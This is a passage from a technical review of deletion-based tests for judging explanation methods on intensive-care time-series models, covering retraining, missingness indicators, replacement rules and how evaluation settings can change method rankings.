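| Model AUC, nothing removed | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| Random order | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Occlusion of blocks | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
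| GradientSHAP | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| Single-cell ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect, which inserts one real value at a time into an otherwise all-zero record and measures how much the output changes, came first on every model. Integrated Gradients was hardly better than a random order on the convolutional network. Occlusion of blocks was slightly worse than random on IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network that calculates its own importance scores.

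Removing cells at random barely affected these models, probably because the table contains so many copies of the same values. Meng and colleagues filled gaps from both earlier and later measurements, and age appears in every hour. If ROAR removes one copy of a laboratory result because an explanation flagged it, the retrained model can still use the same number from the next cell. Hooker and colleagues warned that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. Explanations that give all the copies similar scores may therefore do better under ROAR than those that concentrate on the last few hours, regardless of which hours the original model used.

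#### What the new model can learn

The pattern of removed cells can also reveal the outcome the model has to predict. Suppose an explanation flags lactate mostly in patients whom the model expects to die. When the training mean replaces those values, a lactate of exactly that mean becomes a sign of high risk. The new model can learn this sign and stay accurate, so a good explanation gets a poor score. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise this problem of information leakage in *F-Fidelity*. It could be especially serious in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of autism that based its removals on average attributions for each group of participants and each facial emotion. If the removed positions differed between emotions, they could reveal the emotion the network was supposed to recognise.

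Cai and colleagues identify another source of leftover information: removing values in order of their signed scores leaves those that count strongly against the prediction, and a new model can learn from them. Ranking by absolute score, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids this. Cai and colleagues also recommend keeping the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them. In an image example with only 10% of the inputs left, retraining on the top-ranked inputs gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than retraining on those left after removal by signed score.

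A more basic objection is that retraining tests a different model. If the original network relied on sodium and the retrained one learns to calculate it from the anion gap, removing sodium won't lower accuracy, even though an explanation that highlighted sodium was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Their argument supports explanations that do well under ROAR but gives much less reason to reject those that do badly.

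Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists uses of the method on images, text, graphs and time series.

Two alternatives to full retraining need less computation and stay closer to the original model. Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked inputs and retrain only the final layer. This was 100 times faster than full retraining when they used a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the model once on records with randomly removed values, then use it to test every explanation. In those tests, they remove no more than they did during fine-tuning. Because the random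 removals don't depend on any explanation, the model can't learn an explanation's pattern from them.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test by adding increasing amounts of noise to Integrated Gradients explanations, so they knew the correct order of quality. When they removed the lowest-ranked values from data from faulty boilers, the rank correlation with that order was 0.86 for their test, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for a test without retraining. When they removed the highest-ranked values instead, all three tests recovered the order almost perfectly. A hospital version would be practical because it needs only one fine-tuned model, but it would score that model rather than the one in use on the ward.

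### True to the model or true to the data

These remedies give different results partly because they measure different things. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this difference for Shapley values, which need the model's expected output when only some inputs are known. The observational version fills in the unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional version draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones.

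They illustrated the difference with a linear model that uses age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The data came from 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional value was zero. Its observational value was not zero, because BMI is correlated with variables the model used. Critics of the observational version consider this a plain error, while critics of the interventional version answer that it evaluates the model on impossible records, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic one.

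Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, needs to know what the bank's model used. In a test on loan data, they replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with the mean. This lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the features were ranked by interventional scores than by observational ones. That result was nearly inevitable, because for a linear model the interventional score equals the change the test measures.

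Biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response care less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to genes the model had not used.

A deletion test that is true to the model changes the flagged value and leaves everything else alone, even if the resulting record is unlikely. Replacing the value with a fixed one or with a draw from other patients does this. A test that is true to the data replaces the value with one that fits the rest of the record, so a measurement with a close substitute will score near zero. ROAR is mostly true to the data, because a retrained model can use any substitute that remains.

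Most clinical deletion tests are meant to show which values a trained model relied on, so they should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues take the same view of most uses of explanations. But the out-of-distribution objection still applies, because a model's response to an impossible blood pressure is weak evidence of how it handles real patients' data.

Removing closely related variables together would reduce the conflict. If an evaluator removes systolic, diastolic and mean pressure at once and generates all three from the rest of the record, the new values can agree with each other without restoring the old ones. Choosing the groups takes medical knowledge as well as statistics. Tonekaboni and colleagues grouped variables by correlation to score them jointly, and their method put systolic and diastolic pressure in one group with heart rate, but mean pressure in another. If an evaluator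 removed only the first group, a generator could use the mean pressure to recover much of the removed information.

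## Removing the fact that a measurement was taken

Removing a value, or even a group of related values, usually leaves evidence that staff measured something. If an evaluator replaces a high lactate result with an average one, the model may still receive a missingness indicator or the time since the last measurement. Either input can show that somebody ordered the test, and the order itself can affect the prediction.

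### Informative missingness

Doctors order lactate tests mostly when they suspect a serious problem such as sepsis or heavy bleeding. A network trained on patient records can learn that a lactate test is a bad sign whatever its result, and that a night without one is a good sign.

In *MGP-AttTCN*, Rosnati and Fortuin (2019) describe missing medical data as the result of a conscious decision. They had to score organ failure in MIMIC-III patients who lacked some of the required tests. A clinician told them that standard practice is to assume healthy values, because a doctor who expected an abnormal value would usually have measured it. With this assumption, they identified 7,936 patients with sepsis. An earlier set of labels, which gave no total score if any component was missing, identified only 1,797. The different handling of missing tests probably accounts for much of that gap.

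Sicker patients also have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia and found that those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. In *MILM*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) found more laboratory measurements and clinical notes in MIMIC-IV intensive care stays that ended in death than in those the patient survived.

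### Predicting diagnoses from the pattern of tests

Lipton and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from this pattern. They compared forward-fill with zeros, and also trained each model with missingness indicators added and with the indicators alone. The indicators record which of 13 variables staff measured in each hour, but not the results. The models predicted 128 diagnoses, and the table gives the AUC pooled over all of them.

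| Input | Logistic regression | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.811 | 0.826 | 0.866 |
| Forward-fill | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.860 |
| Zeros and indicators | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.873 |
| Forward-fill and indicators | 0.824 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| Indicators only | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.841 |

A model that ranked diagnoses by how common they are, regardless of the patient, would score 0.713 on this measure. The best LSTM scores 0.160 higher. The LSTM with indicators alone scores 0.128 higher, which is 80% of the best LSTM's improvement.

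Adding indicators to the values helped the LSTM by less than 0.01. One likely reason is that the filled table already reveals much of the measurement pattern through exact zeros or repeats. Lipton and colleagues conclude that developers may never be able to hide this pattern completely from a powerful model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* similarly notes that its own prediction model could still use some information about measurement patterns after a separate network had filled the gaps.

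The pattern matters more for some diagnoses than for others. For kidney failure requiring dialysis, the LSTM scored 0.904 with indicators alone and 0.855 with forward-filled values alone. The test set contained only about 25 dialysis patients, so it is uncertain which input is better, but the indicators were clearly highly informative. For seizure disorders, the LSTM scored 0.643 with indicators and 0.761 with values.

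An evaluator could therefore replace every value in a record and still leave the network with much of the information it needs. But Lipton and colleagues trained the indicator-only network from scratch, and a network that also receives values may rely on the indicators less.

### Contradictory records

Replacing a value without updating the other inputs can also make the record inconsistent. Suppose a model receives three inputs per hour for the invented lactate patient: the forward-filled value, the indicator and the hours since the previous measurement. The table compares two ways an evaluator could remove the hour-4 result.

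| Hour | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original record** | | | | | | | |
| Lactate | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours since previous measurement | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **One-cell carry-forward, value only** | | | | | | | |
| Lactate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
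| Hours since previous measurement | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Consistent removal** | | | | | | | |
| Lactate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Indicator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours since previous measurement | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

After the value-only edit, the inputs for hour 4 describe a new measurement of 1.8, but the inputs for hour 5 describe a value of 4.2 carried forward from a measurement one hour earlier. They can't both be true. Forward-fill never produces such a record, so the network has never trained on one, and any change in its output may come from the contradiction.

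The mismatch matters most for networks that rely heavily on these extra inputs. For example, if the indicator at hour 4 is still 1, GRU-D treats the inserted 1.8 as a new result. With the correct indicator, it would treat 1.8 as four hours old and move it part of the way toward the mean.

Changing only the indicator causes the reverse problem. The value at hour 4 is still 4.2, but the indicator now marks that hour as unmeasured, so the value should be 1.8, carried forward from the laboratory result at hour 0.

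Some value-only edits produce a coherent record. If the evaluator writes 1.8 into all four cells from hour 4 to hour 7 and leaves the other inputs unchanged, the record describes a patient whose second test came back at 1.8, rather than a patient who had no second test.

### Consistent removal, step by step

To remove the measurement itself, the evaluator has to go back to the data from before imputation:

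1. Delete the result from the list of timestamped measurements.
2. Rebuild the cell for that hour. If the laboratory reported another lactate in the same hour, use that result and leave the indicator at 1. Otherwise, set the indicator to 0.
3. Recalculate the elapsed time for every hour up to and including the next measurement. In the example, the input at hour 8 changes from 4 to 8, although the hour-8 result stays.
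4. Fill the gaps again with the same imputation rule as in training.
5. Recalculate any summaries. Some of Lipton and colleagues' simpler models received features such as how often staff measured a variable and when they first and last did so.

Step 4 means that the correct filler depends on the model. If a model was trained on zero-imputed data without indicators or elapsed times, inserting a zero removes a measurement consistently, because an unmeasured cell would also hold zero. In a model trained on forward-filled data, the same zero represents an average lactate. Two evaluators who both report "zero replacement" may therefore have removed different things. DeltaSHAP avoids this ambiguity for the latest hour by removing only actual measurements and then forward-filling as in training.

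Laboratories report many tests together, which makes it harder to remove a single result. In Chung and colleagues' mortality data, six parts of the standard blood count, including white cells, red cells and average red cell size, each have 4.73 or 4.74 results per patient in the first 24 hours. Deleting one white cell result would leave the other five parts in place, so the model could still detect that a blood count was ordered. It would also receive an incomplete blood count, which must be rare in training. Deleting the whole blood count solves both problems, but the score then applies to the whole count, not to the white cell result that the explanation flagged.

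Deleting a patient's only lactate result can also create a record unlike any in the model's training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues, for example, excluded patients who had no lactate result, so their mortality model never trained on such a record.

Even a consistent record may differ from the one that would have existed if nobody had drawn blood at hour 4. The doctor may have ordered the hour-8 test because the hour-4 result was high, and may have given fluids that changed later readings. Consistent removal leaves any such consequences in the record. This is acceptable in a test of which inputs a model used, but the resulting score does not estimate how the patient's care would have differed without the hour-4 test.

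### Models that read a set of measurements

Some networks, such as those Yeo and colleagues tested, need no filler. *Imputation of Longitudinal Data Using GANs* (2025) lists three ways to represent an irregular record: a regular table with gaps, a separate series for each variable, or an unordered set of measurements with their times. SeFT, the network in *Set Functions for Time Series* (Horn, Moor and colleagues, 2020), uses a set in which each measurement has a time, a value and a variable label. A lactate result can be removed from this set without updating any indicators or elapsed times.

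The basic form of the network is

$$f(S) = g\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(s_j)\Big),$$

where $s_j$ is one of the $n$ measurements, $h$ encodes it as a list of numbers, and $g$ turns the average encoding into a prediction. Deleting measurement $k$ leaves an average over the other $n-1$. The same average results from keeping all $n$ places and filling the empty one with the mean of the others:

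$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k} h(s_j) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{j\neq k} h(s_j) + \bar{h}_{-k}\Big),$$

where $\bar{h}_{-k}$ is the mean encoding of the remaining measurements. For this network, deletion is therefore a form of time-average replacement, applied to encodings instead of raw values.

Deleting a measurement can also leave the prediction unchanged even when the model uses that measurement. Suppose $h$ returns the lactate value and $g$ is $\sigma(\text{mean} - 4)$, as in the earlier example. Deleting the 4.2 lowers the mean from 3.33 to 2.9 and the risk from 0.339 to 0.250. But if all three results were 4.0, deleting any one of them would leave the risk at 0.5.

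Horn and colleagues also considered adding the encodings or taking their maximum. With a sum, deleting a measurement has the same effect as replacing its encoding with zero, and the number of tests alone can give a patient a larger total. With a maximum, deleting a lactate result matters only if its encoding contributed to the maximum. The full SeFT network uses attention, which gives measurements different weights. Deleting one measurement leaves more weight for the others, and can also change how the network divides it, because the weights depend on the whole set.

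A missingness indicator can also act as a hidden replacement value. Lipton and colleagues show this for linear models that receive a zero and an indicator in place of a missing value. Suppose such a model adds 0.5 to its score for each mmol/L of lactate, and adds 0.6 when lactate is unmeasured. It treats an unmeasured lactate like a result of 1.2, so a consistent removal amounts to inserting 1.2. The model learns that number in training, and it is low if doctors tend to skip the test in healthier patients. A recurrent network is more flexible. In Lipton and colleagues' example, it might infer that one patient's heart rate is missing because the patient went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency.

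Deleting a measurement without filling in a value therefore still compares it with a reference, which is whatever the model has learned about patients whose doctors did not order the test.

### Searching for measurements to remove

Explanation methods that learn a mask have difficulty with this kind of removal. Crabbé and van der Schaar adjust the mask gradually, so they require the altered record to change smoothly as a mask entry moves between 0 and 1. An evaluator can blend two lactate values in this way, but a measurement was either taken or not. Removing one changes its indicator from 1 to 0, and the time since the last measurement, as recorded an hour later, jumps from one hour to, for example, five. Because of these jumps, the method has no gradient for choosing which measurement to remove next.

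In *Contimask*, Moebus, Braun and Holz (2025) address this problem for irregular time series. They translate existing mask-based methods into continuous time, where measurements can have any timestamp, and show under which conditions those methods still apply. They also criticise the methods for neglecting the timing and structure of the observed data, including informative missingness. Contimask can also use alterations that have no gradient, such as simulating that part of the data was never observed.

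It searches for these alterations with neuroevolution, which creates many variants of a neural network, scores each one, and modifies the best to produce the next round. The search needs only a score for each variant, so the altered record can change in discrete steps. Trying every possibility would be impractical, since 82 measurements, about the average number of laboratory results in Chung and colleagues' mortality data, have roughly $5 \times 10^{24}$ possible subsets.

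*ES-Mask* (Sun, 2023) had already used an evolutionary search to explain predictions on MIMIC-III, but for a different purpose. It looks for runs of consecutive hours that share one importance score, which makes the explanation easier to read, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

Moebus and colleagues applied Contimask to a real sepsis prediction task in which 90% of the data is missing. They report that it detected how structural differences in the data can bias a model. Tests that change only values would miss a bias caused by which measurements exist, because they leave the pattern of missing measurements unchanged. But a deletion test that simulates missing measurements would probably favour Contimask over other explanation methods, because the test and Contimask would share a replacement rule.

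### Language models and sampling patterns

A record can also be represented as text, without filling gaps. Chung and colleagues write each measurement as a line with its time, test name and result, and insert radiology reports or care notes between the lines in time order. They then fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to predict death in hospital or a short stay from the first 24 hours. An evaluator can delete a whole line, or delete only the result and keep the time and test name.

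One version of the model was trained directly on complete records. Another, MILM-2S, first learned to predict from records with all results removed and then trained on complete ones. When all results were hidden at test time, MILM-2S predicted better than the directly trained model on all four data sets. On the two from MIMIC-IV, the directly trained model did no better than Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning.

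The directly trained model may have predicted poorly because it had never trained on records without results, whereas MILM-2S had. The experiment therefore can't establish that the directly trained model didn't use the timing of tests. Hiding results also creates an out-of-distribution problem, which training on incomplete records reduces, much as fine-tuning does in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

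### The value and the decision to measure it

A deletion test can ask how much a result mattered or how much it mattered that staff ran the test. For a model that can process a record with the result hidden, the total effect of a measurement splits into two parts:

$$f(\text{full}) - f(\text{deleted}) = \underbrace{f(\text{full}) - f(\text{hidden})}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{f(\text{hidden}) - f(\text{deleted})}_{\text{having measured it}}.$$

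Most models for tabular data can't process a hidden result, so the evaluator has to insert a stand-in and leave the indicator at 1. The choice of stand-in changes the split. Suppose the lactate model also counts the number of lactate tests, $n$, and predicts

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(\text{mean of the 12 cells} + 0.5n - 5.5).$$

The invented patient has three tests and a risk of 0.339, as before. If the hour-4 result had been a normal 1.8, the same as at hour 0, the risk would be 0.187, and deleting the test consistently would lower it to 0.123. Because the previous value used as the stand-in is also 1.8, the result itself has no effect, and the whole difference of 0.065 comes from having measured it.

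Another reasonable replacement is the typical result when doctors order this test, say 3.3. Inserting it from hour 4 to hour 7 would give a risk of 0.276. By that comparison, ordering the test raised the risk by 0.153 and the normal result lowered it by 0.088. This is closer to how a doctor would describe the situation, in which somebody was worried enough to order a test and the result was reassuring. An explanation test that only deletes the measurement would capture just the small difference between these two larger effects.

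Chung and colleagues ran an experiment on real data that allows a similar separation of a test's result from the fact that the test was done, without using a replacement value. Laboratories often take an hour or so to report a result, so some tests are still pending when a model makes its prediction at hour 24. In the mortality data, 3.3% of laboratory results and 13.5% of radiology notes are pending at that point. The table shows the AUC of MILM-2S with those results and notes, with only a record that the tests or scans took place, and with no record of them.

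| Pending results at hour 24 | Death in hospital | Short stay |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in full | 0.813 ± 0.007 | 0.788 ± 0.002 |
| Result hidden, time and name kept | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.771 ± 0.004 |
| Whole entry deleted | 0.795 ± 0.008 | 0.776 ± 0.003 |

For predicting death, nearly half of the drop in performance from deleting the entries comes from removing the fact that staff had ordered the tests. This share is only a rough estimate, because the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. For predicting a short stay, the model did slightly worse with the names and times than without them. Chung and colleagues suggest that the second round of training erased some of what the model had learned about timing. The model had also never trained on records that mix complete and incomplete entries.

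Their data may understate how much the decision to order a test matters in general, because they included only MIMIC-IV patients with at least 64 laboratory results in the first day. This excludes many of the patients whose doctors were least worried.

Relying on doctors' decisions is not necessarily a fault in a model. Lipton and colleagues point out that doctors do the same when they read a chart and infer a colleague's opinion from the tests the colleague ordered. But those decisions can change, including in response to the model's predictions. If a hospital starts measuring lactate every six hours in every patient, an order no longer signals concern, and a model that learned to treat it as a warning will overestimate the risk of patients who are well. A deletion test that replaces only values can't identify such a model in advance, because it doesn't remove the orders.

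## How much an evaluator's choice of rule can change the verdict

Most of the clinical papers test explanations under one or two replacement rules. A few researchers have varied the rule to see whether the ranking of explanation methods stays the same. They worked mostly with general time series, such as engine sensor readings, or with images, and none used intensive care records. Their results show how a ranking can depend on the rule, but not how often this happens with hospital data.

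### Sixteen rules and seven explanation methods

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) trained convolutional networks on three public data sets. FordA and FordB contain sensor readings in two classes, and ElectricDevices contains the power use of seven classes of appliance. For each record, they removed the highest-ranked values in small steps until the predicted class changed or three quarters of the values were gone. The score is the number of records whose predicted class changed.

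The evaluation used 16 replacement rules. Nine edit single values, and seven edit a stretch covering a tenth of the series. The inserted values include zero, several means, the maximum, the minimum, random values and values outside the normal range.

On ElectricDevices, four of the seven explanation methods come first under at least one rule. DeepLIFT comes first under seven rules, Saliency (the model's plain gradient) under four and Integrated Gradients under three. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of a record, comes first under two. Schlegel and Keim still name KernelSHAP the best performer on this data set because it has the highest single count, 8,906 of 8,926 records, when the replacement is the data set's maximum. Its lowest count under any rule is 5,943.

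FordA has an even sharper reversal.

| Replacement rule, FordA | Occlusion | Range of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, single values | 2,029 | 1,743–1,746 |
| Inverted value, single values | 1,639 | 1,743–1,744 |
| Zero, stretches | 1,807 | 1,743–1,789 |
| Abnormally low value, stretches | 1,639 | 1,768–2,088 |

Occlusion ranks first under six of the 16 replacement rules and last under the other ten. All six insert zero or a mean, which are nearly the same number in these standardised series, so they are closer to two distinct rules than to six. Occlusion probably also replaced values with zero, the usual software default, and this similarity may have helped it under those six rules. But on FordB it ranked last under every rule, including zero.

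The near-identical scores of the other six methods are suspicious. Their usual count of 1,743 is 48.4% of the FordA records, close to the 48.7% that belong to one of the two classes. On FordB, the usual count is 48.9% and the class share is 48.8%. The network probably assigns almost any heavily altered record to the same class. Every record that started in the other class would then change, whatever the explanation flagged, and the test couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that the network trained on FordB had learned to recognise one class and put everything else in the other.

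### Class-dependent effects

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They hypothesize that a network learns to associate certain values with a certain class. If the replacement resembles class A, removing important values from a class B record moves the prediction toward A, which is the kind of change the test is designed to detect. But a class A record still looks like class A after its important values are removed, so the explanation scores poorly even though it identified the right values.

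They used the same three data sets plus Wafer, two convolutional networks (ResNet and InceptionTime) and five explanation methods. They tried six replacement rules and also nine constants from −2 to 2. For each record, they removed up to half of the values, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and calculated a degradation score:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}}\big).$$

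Here $q_i$ is the probability of the original class after $i$ of the $m$ steps. A positive score means that removing highly ranked values lowered this probability more than removing low-ranked ones did. To show differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two classes' average scores from the overall average. Because they sampled 300 records from each class, the result equals the lower of the two class averages. The table shows results for occlusion on InceptionTime with zeros as the replacement.

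| Data set | Average score | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

The FordA average of 0.205 therefore combines a score of about 0.41 in one class with about zero in the other. ElectricDevices looks better, but the adjustment averages over all 21 pairs of its seven classes, which can hide a large gap between two classes.

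The rules with the highest average scores often had the largest class gaps. The best constant also varied with the data set and the network. On FordA and FordB it was often 0.5, while negative constants mostly gave negative adjusted scores. These results fit the hypothesis, although Baer and colleagues did not directly test what the networks had associated with each value.

In their tables, the ranking of the five methods on Wafer with InceptionTime also nearly reverses when the replacement changes from zeros to random noise. Occlusion scored highest with zeros (0.278) and lowest with noise (−0.204). GradientSHAP scored highest with noise (0.177) but only 0.050 with zeros.

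### Why average-looking values favour survival

In mortality prediction, zero in standardised data represents an average intensive care patient, and most such patients survive. In the earlier lactate model, a record filled with the population mean of 2.0 has a 0.881 probability of survival. An explanation that flags every lactate cell is correct for every patient, because lactate is the model's only input.

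| Steady lactate | Predicted class | Its probability | After replacement | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Death | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| 3.0 | Survival | 0.731 | 0.881 | −0.150 |
| 1.0 | Survival | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.072 |

If 5% of patients resemble the first row, 45% the second and 50% the third, the average is 0.007, and a reader would conclude that the explanation was worthless. Accuracy has a similar limit. Only the first group can change class, so even a perfect explanation can change only 5% of the classifications, just as the FordA scores stopped near 48%.

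Carry-forward can move predictions in either direction because it restores earlier values, which look safer for a deteriorating patient and more dangerous for a recovering one. Replacing values with the patient's own average keeps most patients near their original level, so predictions may not move much for either class.

Replacing values with zeros may not make every network more likely to predict survival. When Jang and colleagues replaced ContraLSP's top-ranked cells with zeros, a convolutional network changed 41.7% of its classifications. Far fewer patients than that die, so the network almost certainly switched many predictions from survival to death. Before testing any explanation, evaluators can check which prediction a rule favors by using it to replace every value in a record.

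### Choosing settings to suit a method

An evaluator who knows that the rule matters can exploit it. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström search the settings that image researchers commonly use for those that most favour a chosen explanation method. An evaluator has to decide:

- how many pixels to remove at each step
- what to put in their place
- whether to rescale the attributions first
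- whether to start with the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels
- when to stop
- how to turn the series of model outputs into one score.

The study compared three explanation methods under 18 combinations of settings: three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of random noise and a blur), and attributions with or without rescaling. The methods were Saliency, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network one layer at a time. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are replaced, so lower is better. The table gives the results for small chest X-rays.

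| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method comes first under the settings chosen for it. Saliency and KernelSHAP each lead the other by only 0.4 under those settings, on 500 images and with no margin of error reported, so the difference could be noise. On two of the other three data sets, Saliency stayed first in every search, so an evaluator can't always get the winner they want.

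Wickstrøm and colleagues optimised each method separately, which cut its score by about two thirds or more. Part of that improvement is probably an artefact, because the score appears to be a sum over the steps, so doubling the step size roughly halves it even if the explanation stays the same.

The Mean Resilience Rank, proposed as a safeguard, ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks, where lower is better. Across all four data sets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Saliency came last even though the usual settings had put it first on three data sets. Averaging makes it harder to pick one setting that favours a particular method, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. On standardised hospital data, for example, the population mean is zero, so including both "zero" and "population mean" would count one rule twice.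 The ranks also depend on which other methods are compared, and the number of tests grows quickly with each added setting.

### What the remedies can and can't fix

The most common advice is to report results under several rules. Schlegel and Keim recommend this, as Leung and colleagues did for the stopping rules in the WinIT paper. It shows when a winner depends on a single rule, though often the results will differ little. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested five data sets and four classifiers and found that the choice made little difference in most combinations. One exception was a network that classified stars by their changing brightness. Using one kind of mean in the test favoured explanations computed from a zero baseline, and using another favoured those computed from an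 average baseline. Running more rules can't show which result to believe or expose a fault that all the rules share.

Splitting results by class, as Baer and colleagues recommend, would show whether a mortality test responds only to patients predicted to die. Reporting a separate score for each class is safer here than using the class-adjusted score. Suppose 10% of patients are predicted to die and have a degradation score of 0.4, while the rest score zero. The average is 0.04, and the class-adjusted score subtracts half the gap between the classes, giving −0.16, which wrongly suggests that the explanation ranks values backwards. The score for predicted deaths will be noisier because there are fewer of them.

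A gap between classes doesn't prove that the replacement rule is at fault, because explanations can be better for one class than for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, simulated eight data sets in which they knew where the signal was. In seven of them, explanations matched the known locations better for the class with the stronger or longer signal. The deletion test favoured the other class in six, so it can rank the classes wrongly.

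Taking replacement values from the opposite class is one way to give every prediction room to change. Papadeas and colleagues use a test that averages the records of each class and runs the model on those averages. For each record, the test then inserts values from the average with the lowest model probability for that record's predicted class. In mortality prediction, a predicted survivor would normally receive values from the average patient who died. This rewards explanations for flagging reassuring results, but it also gives more weight to values far from that average patient's.

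*NVExplain* uses random and lowest-ranked removal as controls for forecasting models. A forecast step passes only if removing the top-ranked past values changes it by a minimum amount and by clearly more than the control removals do. Random rankings passed 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the data set. On exchange rates, a ranking by attention weights passed 13.3% of the time, less than the random ranking's 17.3%. On another data set, removing the top values by attention had twice the effect of random removal, but removing the bottom values had an even larger effect, so the ranking would have looked successful if compared only with random removal.

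Controls detect a ranking that is reversed or no better than chance. They use the same replacement as the main test, so they can't show whether that replacement is suitable. A random ranking can also be too easy to beat in hospital data. Carrying the previous value forward into a single cell changes nothing if that cell was already a forward-filled copy, so any method that flags real measurements would beat a random ranking. Drawing the random cells only from real measurements would be a fairer control.

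Detecting some failures requires a control designed for them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) included an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the model. The edge detector was among the best methods when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. In intensive care data, rankings by abnormality or recency could serve as similar controls.

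Rank agreement measures how stable an ordering is. In the Wafer example above, the orderings produced with zeros and with random noise have a rank correlation of −0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. Tomsett and colleagues also checked agreement from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After they removed 100 pixels in order of importance, the statistic was 0.37 with mean replacement and 0.13 with random colours, both well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The method with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image, and presumably for a particular patient. But high agreement doesn't make a ranking correct, since two rules with the same bias will agree, and low agreement may only mean that the methods are nearly tied.

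Evaluators who fix the replacement rule in advance cannot choose it by its results. Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020) published such a plan, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, before running their experiments. They specified seven replacement rules, three ways to select the values to remove, and random controls of matching size. They also warned that setting values to zero can itself help a network to classify. Seven rules, 15 explanation methods, six kinds of network and three tasks allow at least 1,890 combinations, so evaluators could still emphasise selected results unless the plan named one main comparison. Fixing a rule early also does not improve a poor rule. The ContraLSP paper took its average and zero replacements from Enguehard rather than choosing them to suit its own method, yet it criticises both as unrealistic.

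### Settings a paper must state

Anyone repeating some of the tests in this field would have to guess at settings such as the STD-BAL total or the constant that Jang and colleagues used for missing entries. A full statement needs little space. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on image explanations, lists its settings in seven short entries, down to the width of the blur. For a deletion test on clinical time series, a paper should state:

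- the prediction task, the patients included and the number in each class
- the time step of the table, the imputation rule, the default before a first measurement, and whether standardisation came before or after imputation
- which cells the evaluator could remove, and whether they included filled cells and fixed facts such as age
- whether the ranking used signed or absolute attributions, whether it was separate for each patient, and how the software broke ties
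- how many cells the evaluator removed, in what steps, and whether together or one after another
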